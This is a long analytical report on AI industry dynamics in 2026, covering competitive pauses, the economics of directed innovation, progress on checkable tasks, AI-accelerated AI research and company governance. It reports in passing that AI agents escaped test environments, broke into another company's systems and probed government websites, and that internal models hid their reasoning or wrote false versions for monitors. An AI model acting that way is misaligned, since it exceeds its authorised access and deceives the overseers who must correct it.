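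During this pause OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, partly slowed down too. Its models had also escaped from test environments, and 北京商报 reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. But Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI caught up later that month by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1.

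A rough calculation suggests that the September pause put little of OpenAI's lead at risk. Astra had led Anthropic's best model by two points on Epoch's index, where the record had been rising by 14 points a year. If OpenAI had stood still for eleven days while Anthropic kept to that trend, Anthropic would have gained about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the gap. The pause may have set OpenAI back further, since OpenAI also lost a training run and a product launch, but it was level with the leader again by the end of November.

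The pauses count against the strongest version of the theory, in which no company can stop even briefly. Shelving GPT-6.1 is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI held back a nearly finished product without any promise from its competitors. But the company also had selfish reasons for caution. Its agents had broken into another company's systems and behaved unexpectedly on government websites, and employees had resigned. A short delay could therefore benefit OpenAI even if every rival kept racing. Experts interviewed by the Russian business station BFM.ru for *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) doubted that OpenAI was willing to give its competitors time, and thought public relations might have played a part.

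OpenAI's proposals suggest that it doesn't expect to hold back alone for long. Altman told employees in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies, Siddiqui reported. The same month, Lehane wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open* (2026) that work inside individual companies wouldn't be enough, and asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. By December OpenAI was proposing common limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards worked. It argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal didn't specify where the first limit would be or how a company would pass it.

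If the companies are in the second game, shared checks like these could be enough, because each would learn that the others were being careful. In the first game, the companies would also need penalties and a government willing to impose them. President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" in September because he wanted to keep America's lead over China, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

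The events of 2026 show that a leading company can stay competitive after a delay of weeks, particularly when its main rival also has safety problems. They don't show that it could do so after a much longer delay. At the pace of Epoch's trend, a company that stopped alone for six months would lose about seven points relative to its rivals, more than three times Astra's lead in September.

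## How profit and measurable scores shape what AI becomes good at

Competition explains how fast AI companies move better than it explains what they build. Each company must still decide whether its next model should be better at writing software, settling insurance claims or helping nurses. That choice depends largely on what customers will pay for and whether researchers can tell during training that a model is improving.

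### Where profit sends research

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, set out a model of how profit steers invention. The economy in the model uses two inputs, H and L, which could be skilled and unskilled workers. Inventors can design machines for either one, and they go where the profit is larger. The profit from machines for H, divided by the profit from machines for L, is

(pH/pL)^(1/β) × (H/L)

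Here pH and pL are the prices of the goods that each input makes, H/L is the amount of one input relative to the other, and β is the share of income that goes to workers rather than machines. The first factor is the price effect. A machine is more profitable if it helps make expensive goods, and goods tend to be expensive when the input used to make them is scarce. The second factor is the market-size effect, which favours machines that more people can use.

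Suppose there are three times as many H workers as L workers, their goods sell for 0.8 times as much, and β is 0.5. The ratio is then

0.8² × 3 = 1.92

so inventors earn nearly twice as much by designing for the larger group, even though its goods are cheaper. The price ratio would have to fall below about 0.58 before the smaller group became the better target.

A plentiful input also makes its goods cheap. Which input is more profitable to invent for therefore depends on how easily the economy can substitute one for the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. If neither set of machines starts ahead and demand favours neither kind of goods, the profit ratio is (H/L)^((σ − 1)/σ). When σ is 2, a group three times as large offers 1.7 times the profit, so inventors work for the larger group. When σ is 0.5, it offers only a third of the profit, so they work for the scarce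 input instead.

There is some evidence for the market-size effect in the drug industry. In "Market Size in Innovation" (2004), Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used changes in the age of the American population to identify which types of drugs had gained potential customers, and found that companies introduced more new drugs of those types. But the size of a market also depends on what customers can pay, so a disease that kills millions of poor people can still attract little research.

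### Replacing workers or assisting them

The model applies to AI if L stands for human labour and H for capital, mainly computing power. Software that assists workers makes labour more productive, while software that replaces them expands the range of tasks capital can do.

Consider a call centre with 100 employees who each cost $40,000 a year. Software that does the whole job is worth up to $4 million a year to the owner. Software that lets each employee handle 20% more calls allows 83 people to do the same work, which saves about $670,000. A developer who could build either product could aim for about six times as much revenue by replacing the staff. The two products are not entirely distinct, though, because the assisting software also removes 17 jobs unless better service brings in more calls.

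Automation can also slow itself down by lowering wages. "The Race between Man and Machine" (2018), by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, describes how lower wages make further automation less profitable and encourage inventors to create new tasks for people. This effect lasts only while people do some tasks better than machines. The founders of Mechanize think full automation is inevitable and expect those tasks to run out.

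Some economists think markets push AI too far toward replacing workers. "How AI Fails Us" (2021), by Divya Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, blames the field's ambitions as well as its customers. It argues that AI researchers treat intelligence as something a machine has on its own and measure success by whether the machine matches a person. Personal computers and Wikipedia came from a different tradition, which tried to help people think and work together.

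Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson also point to a more mundane cause, the tax system, in "Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?" (2023). Acemoglu and two co-authors had earlier estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, and equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. At rates of 30% and 5%, an employer would pay $130 for work that costs $100 before tax, and $115.50 for a machine that does the same work and costs $110 before tax. The employer would buy the machine even though it uses more of society's resources.

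In "Steering Technological Progress", Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that whether a government should prefer technology that raises the demand for labour depends on how well it can redistribute income. Suppose a technology that replaces workers gains owners $130 and costs workers $30, while one that assists workers gains them $40 and owners $30. Replacement creates more in total, $100 compared with $70. To leave workers as well off under replacement as under assistance, the government must transfer $70 to them from owners. If owners lose less than $1.43 for each dollar workers receive, both groups can do better with replacement. If they lose more, or the government never makes the transfer, the assisting technology may be the better choice. Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering becomes less useful once labour has lost most of its value, and that governments should then rely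 more on redistribution.

Supporters of replacing workers with AI say that keeping a person in the process limits what it can achieve. If someone still has to do a tenth of every job by hand, output per worker can rise at most tenfold, however good the software is. Erik Brynjolfsson argues nearly the opposite in "The Turing Trap" (2022). If inventors in ancient Greece had automated every task of their day, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and free time, but no vaccines. This is a good argument against only automating today's jobs, but a weaker one against AI that can also do tasks nobody has thought of yet.

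In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) go further and blame an economy that aims at endless growth. They expect efficiency gains to increase production rather than reduce resource use, and they want caps on resource use, treatment of AI as a shared resource, and tools that people control in place of AI agents. They also say that developing AI in such an economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. That doesn't follow, because a company that wants to grow can train a model simply to answer customers' questions. Abolishing private profit also didn't stop the Soviet Union from pursuing heavy industry and weapons.

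Early employment data fit the concern about replacement. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study of American payroll records. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The losses were mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. The comparison can't fully rule out other causes, such as a downturn in hiring at technology companies.

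### What workers want and what start-ups build

Workers would choose differently from the market, but perhaps less so than critics suggest. In "Future of Work with AI Agents" (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 of their tasks, and asked 52 AI experts how well current systems could do the same tasks. Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work, but only 17.1% in arts, design and media. When choosing how much control to keep, workers in 45.2% of occupations most often preferred an equal partnership with AI.

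The team then matched the tasks with the products of start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a large American start-up investor. It found that 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers had little wish to automate. Workers felt this way about roughly 54% of all tasks, so if the same cut-off applies to both figures, start-ups that picked tasks at random would have missed workers' wishes more often. The survey is better evidence that start-ups neglect some tasks workers want automated than that they target tasks workers want to keep. Employers usually buy the software, and workers' wishes affect Acemoglu's formula only if they change what employers will pay.

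### Whether company research is narrower

Companies influence AI's direction through their research as well as their products. In "A narrowing of AI research?" (2020), Joel Klinger and colleagues analysed the topics of AI preprints and found that the field's diversity had stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers but had more influence. Company researchers specialised in deep learning, which needs a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, social effects and health.

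Companies have gained influence over AI research. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new American AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. These figures show who can afford to do the research, but not whether companies crowded out better ideas. Researchers may have turned to deep learning both because it worked and because their employers had the chips for it.

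AI may also narrow the sciences that use it. In a 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million research papers, Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Some of this advantage may come from ambitious scientists adopting AI sooner. AI-assisted research also covered a 4.6% smaller range of topics, apparently because AI is most useful where data is already plentiful. Each scientist can benefit from choosing a data-rich topic while science as a whole explores less.

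### Why checkable tasks improve first

An ability can be valuable and still be hard to train. Companies improve reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. People can't mark millions of attempts, so the grader has to be a program. It can check mathematics problems against an answer key and code by running tests.

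The grader must be especially reliable on problems the model rarely solves. Suppose a model gets a problem right once in 100 attempts, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rewards the 10 correct ones and 99 wrong ones, so more than 90% of the rewards reinforce wrong answers. If the grader accepts only one wrong answer in a thousand, about 91% of the rewards go to correct answers. Companies can train another model to grade essays or business plans, but that model's grading errors are harder to find, and the model being trained may learn to earn higher scores without doing better work.

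Recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: its general index, an index of mathematics tests and a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

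In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz reported that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Even a low success rate can be useful in mathematics, because a reliable check can discard the failures. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that a proof checker catches.

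These results also help separate the effect of scores from that of profit. Few customers pay for proofs, so profit alone can't explain why AI improved so quickly at mathematics. Prestige helped, and companies hope that better reasoning will carry over to other work. Care for the elderly is a much larger market, but software can't easily measure whether a visit went well. Programming benefits from both profit and scores, because programmers are expensive and tests can check much of their work.

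### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of ten hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

To estimate a horizon, researchers time people on a set of tasks and then run the model on the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they fit a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance that a model with horizon h completes a task of human length t is

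1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 0.86, a model with a ten-hour horizon completes 50% of ten-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks. A long horizon therefore doesn't mean that anyone can leave the model alone with work of that length.

In the original study, horizons had doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Horizons grow ten times longer in a year at this rate, compared with 3.3 times at the older one. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

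The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizons could be growing faster than the published ones.

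### Progress on work that is harder to mark

AI is also improving at some of the many kinds of work that a person has to judge. In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a product in 3D, drawing up architectural plans or making a short animation. The projects had taken freelancers an average of 29 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

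This is the best evidence that recent gains extend beyond tasks with automatic scores. But the freelance projects are unusually well defined. Each has a written brief and a finished product that an evaluator can inspect, and the index leaves out work that needs repeated discussion with the client. The work of a manager who must first figure out what the problem is is harder to check.

METR's November tests included some of that kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers found none of the designs useful, although newer models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Also in November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi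 Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks, but METR's results suggest that models are improving at both.

AI companies' own records show slower progress than the time horizons do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for tasks that its researchers handed to AI agents:

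| Estimated human time | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they handed to agents. The estimates also suggest that AI doesn't always become good at easily checked work first. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Engineers can test and time that code, so its difficulty evidently mattered more than how easy it was to check.

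Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because researchers can score them mechanically. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark trends imply task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data suggest for the same models, and 41 times longer than Google's data suggest. He is right that the trends overstate what a company can delegate today, but the 80% threshold probably exaggerates the gap. If 15% of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible or too vague to finish, even a perfect agent succeeds on only 85%. An agent that does slightly worse on longer tasks can then fall below 80%, which makes the task length measured for it very short.

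### AI that speeds up AI research

Many steps in AI research can be checked. Researchers can measure whether a change to a training program makes it run faster, and a test can often show within days whether a new method works. AI companies also employ many programmers, so they are among the first users of their own coding agents. If better AI speeds up AI research, each advance can make the next one come sooner.

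Whether the loop speeds up depends on how fast the research gets harder. Suppose the first step of progress takes 12 months, each step doubles the speed of research, and each step needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. The second step then takes nine months and the third less than seven, and the total stays under four years no matter how many steps follow. If each step instead needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19. AI makes research faster in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first.

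Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying how AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the team reviewed data on internal models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the increase, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. On that estimate, the pace without AI's help would have been roughly 1.2 times the old one.

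AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the choice of tests, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and readers can't check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, because it might help other AI developers.

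The result still surprised some people in the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only a 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up for the year. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI improving AI with less and less human help. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. She writes that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

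That extrapolation assumes the slower parts of research will speed up too. Suppose checkable work takes up half of a research project, and choosing questions and interpreting results takes up the other half. If AI does the checkable half ten times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8

and even instant work on that half would only double the speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sets out the company's plan to automate more of this work, says people still decide which ideas to pursue. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. The loop's future depends heavily on whether AI gets better at choosing experiments, a skill that current benchmarks measure poorly.

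### Fields at different speeds

Even very capable AI wouldn't speed up every field equally. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They expect the fastest gains where researchers can work by reasoning and simulation, and slower ones where they have to build things or wait for experiments.

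Suppose a drug takes three years to design and seven years to test on patients. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 7.3, so drug development becomes about 1.4 times as fast. With the same speedup, a branch of mathematics in which AI can do all the work becomes ten times as fast. In Ord's model, all of civilisation moves forward together, but in this example ten years would produce a century's worth of progress in mathematics and about 14 years' worth in medicine.

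Political institutions may speed up least of all. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its start to the bombing of Hiroshima. At ten times the speed, it would have taken less than four months, while an American president's term would still have lasted four years. AI could help officials draft laws and compare options, but citizens would still need time to argue and agree, which is Rosa's concern.

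Unequal acceleration can also favour dangerous abilities. Hacking suits training by trial and error because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails. AI can learn to find and repair software weaknesses in the same way, and a company that controls its own servers can install the repair within hours. A hospital may take months because it has to make sure the update won't disable a scanner or a ventilator.

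## What AI companies say they are aiming for and who controls them

AI companies tend to develop abilities that are profitable or whose results can be checked and scored, but the people who run the companies can choose otherwise. A chief executive can assign researchers to a disease even if treating it would earn nothing, or withhold a profitable model. Most of these leaders have published essays about what they want AI to do for the world. Whether anyone could make them act differently depends on who holds the votes, who appoints the directors, and who knows what the company is doing.

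### What the leaders promise

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, was writing about superintelligence instead. His essay "The Gentle Singularity" says that "the takeoff has started" and proposes solving alignment first, so that AI reliably does what people want over the long run, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thought the essay's calm tone was misleading, because he expects things to go badly by default.

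Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes more specific promises. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he estimated that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. His next long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), was mostly about dangers, which Quartz lists as bioterrorism, autocracy, upheaval at work and concentrated wealth. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and bring a "renaissance of democracy and freedom". His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Even so, he called in the essay for the industry to slow down.

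In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it was a "big open question" what people should direct superintelligence toward, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg wants to give everyone their own personal superintelligence*. He argued first in a letter, "Personal Superintelligence", and then at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026) that each person should direct their own. He describes an agent that monitors his sleep, watches him train and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, called this "a dystopian view of a human future" in comments to Osmonbekov (2026) for *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*.

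In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft's Suleyman (2025) proposed systems that mostly specialise in one field, have limited autonomy and stay under human control. He cites a Microsoft program that solved 85% of difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20%. The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, so the gap would probably be smaller in a real hospital.

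Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used to describe his plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe. When he merged it into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, he added the goal of spreading consciousness to the stars. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told the outlet 暗涌 in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, and that China should contribute to basic research rather than only apply other people's work.

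| Leader | Promised good | Who receives it | What would count as having arrived | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | Abundance and scientific discovery | "All of humanity" | AI that outperforms people at most paid work | Users, within limits that society sets |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Cures for most major diseases, growth, stronger democracy | Humanity, with democracies in the lead | AI like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Companies under outside inspection and binding law |
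| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Answers to the hardest scientific problems | Everyone | AI with all the cognitive abilities people have | Governments and scientists working across borders |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Help with each person's own goals | Billions of individual users | A superintelligent agent for everyone | Each user |
| Suleyman (Microsoft) | Better medicine, companionship, clean energy | People in general | Superhuman skill in chosen fields, under control | Left open |
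| Musk (xAI) | Understanding the universe | Not specified | No end point | Not specified |
| Liang (DeepSeek) | AGI and Chinese basic research | Anyone who downloads the models | AGI, without a fixed definition | Not specified |

### Where the aims conflict and where they can't fail

Zuckerberg disagrees with most of the others about who should hold the most capable systems. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business, and concludes that safety comes from a balance of power rather than from restricting what people can use.

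The example is less reassuring than it looks. Meta plans to auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant could still buy more thinking time for an AI lawyer. A court also hears both sides before it acts, whereas an engineered virus could spread during the months defenders need to test and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg would restrict dangerous physical materials and change course if harmful examples appeared, but changing course could come too late if the first example were a pandemic.

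Suleyman has similar hopes but wants AI that can't act outside the limits people set. "We cannot just accelerate at all costs", he told Albergotti (2025) in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. He admits this leaves a collective action problem, because less safe systems may develop faster.

The companies also differ about work. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most paid jobs. Zuckerberg thinks AI should mainly help people invent things, predicts that employment will rise, and warns that the transition will be much harder if companies focused on automating office work lead.

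Some aims are too vague to check. OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity doesn't define success, so the company could point to its free chatbot or hold itself to a stricter test, such as whether the poorest tenth of the world becomes healthier. Suleyman writes that people should reject any technology that doesn't help everyone live happier, healthier lives, but he asks "who gets to judge?" without answering. Amodei's hope for medicine is easier to check, because if most major diseases still have no cure in 2036, events will have gone worse than he thought possible.

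Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. The remaining sentence closely matches the one in OpenAI's charter, so the edit alone is weak evidence of a new aim. But in February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded the team it had created to hold itself to that mission, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

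Company leaders also leave things out of their public statements. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's letter and none of "advertising". Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in one quarter. An agent that knows about a person's health, finances and family would be very valuable to advertisers. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see the user's information, but he doesn't explain how a free service for billions of people would pay for itself if most of them used that mode.

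### Plans to automate AI research

Most of these promises depend on faster research, and several companies plan to speed it up by having AI do AI research. In October 2025 Altman announced internal goals of building a system that could work like a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might fail. In *The Adolescence of Technology* Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation by itself. Eight months later he wrote that this loop of AI building AI had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

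Zuckerberg describes AI self-improvement as a dilemma. A company that doesn't give its AI plenty of computing power to improve itself will fall behind, but the improved system could become stronger than everyone else's combined. He wants companies to build so much computing capacity that most of it can still serve people's own goals.

His own example shows why that may not be enough. He imagines a self-improving system that gets 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power. If it runs on 10% of the world's capacity and the other 90% works at the old efficiency, it has 10 × 100 = 1,000 units of effective computing power and everyone else has 90, which gives it about 92% of the total. Even with 1% of the capacity, it would have just over half. Holding most of the chips therefore protects people only if the systems they direct get the improvements too.

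Amodei would rather slow the use of AI to build better AI. On 30 November 2026 he proposed a "speed limit" and applied a milder version to his own company, Anthropic. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

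If each generation takes 90 days to build and work can't begin until the previous model's wait ends, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days and reduces the number of generations a year from 4.1 to 3.5. A 75-day wait lengthens the cycle to 165 days and reduces the number to 2.2. The true effect would be smaller, since older models could keep working during the wait. Anthropic's choice of the shorter wait for itself makes sense if it fears falling behind by waiting alone.

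### Who can change a company's course

At an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive decides what to build. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each changed this arrangement.

Anthropic described how it is controlled in the papers it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to *Fortune*'s account that month, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, so they don't profit in that way when the share price rises. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their joint company. They would win those votes even if every other shareholder opposed them. A fund that bought a tenth of the remaining voting shares would get about 5% of the votes.

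Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Owning fewer shares may make them more willing to accept a lower price for the sake of safety, but they would also lose less from a bad decision. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days, so five would have to leave.

If Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, their main tool would be to elect directors willing to overrule or dismiss him. The trust's power has no end date, but when Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the rules without the trustees' consent.

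On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has more direct control. In the October 2025 restructuring, it received about 26% of the for-profit company, slightly less than Microsoft, but it alone gained the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. One of its committees can also halt a release on safety grounds. Two things weaken the foundation's oversight. At the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so they were largely supervising themselves. The foundation also has a financial interest in the company's success, since most of its wealth comes from its stake and it has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

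The nonprofit's board used its power once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. O'Sullivan recounts in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that employees threatened to leave in large numbers. Microsoft, which had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Legal control over a company gives a board little power if the company's staff and its supplier of computing power can move elsewhere.

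At Meta, control rests with one man. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the shares, but nearly all of his carry ten votes each. If nobody else held such shares, his part of the vote would be

(13 × 10) / (13 × 10 + 87) = 60%

which is close to the real figure. In August 2026 he wrote that he shouldn't be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence, and announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. The directors can now refuse, but he has enough votes to replace them.

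Hassabis and Suleyman have less freedom than their essays and interviews might suggest, because each runs part of a larger company whose chief executive can overrule him.

A chief executive can change a company's direction quickly between board elections. In mid-August 2026, Anthropic maintained that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Four weeks later, its chief executive, Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

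Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the companies in it police themselves. He points out that Anthropic was ahead at the time and preparing to sell shares, and that a slowdown that preserves every company's position benefits the leader. Amodei's plan partly addresses this objection by having outside evaluators work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, which he wants governments to make compulsory.

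### Models the public never sees

A company can change the course of AI without releasing anything. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed that anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills about models that were far more capable than the public ones and very hard to contain in tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want to stop training new models.

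Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the main points, and some staff have given similar warnings under their own names. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, replied that Coxon was right, according to Axios' *Anthropic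 insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Internal use is already substantial. In August Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2, which its staff used "heavily" for writing code, running agents and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the system was noticeably better than earlier models at many internal tasks and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell.

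When a company releases a model, customers discover its faults, rivals compare it with their own, and researchers and officials can test it. If the company uses the model only internally, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose. The company may also be using the model to help design its successor, so it would have made many decisions before the public saw their results.

If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, a company that keeps each model internal for six months will be using models with horizons about three times as long as those of any model the public can test. A legislator who tried the best public chatbot would be judging older technology than the company was using.

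Zuckerberg says "the most dangerous scenario" is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He suggests that companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, which would let more people know about them, but not the public. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would also increase the number of people who know, but their value depends on what they are allowed to publish, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment showed.

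### Whether talk of inevitability protects the companies

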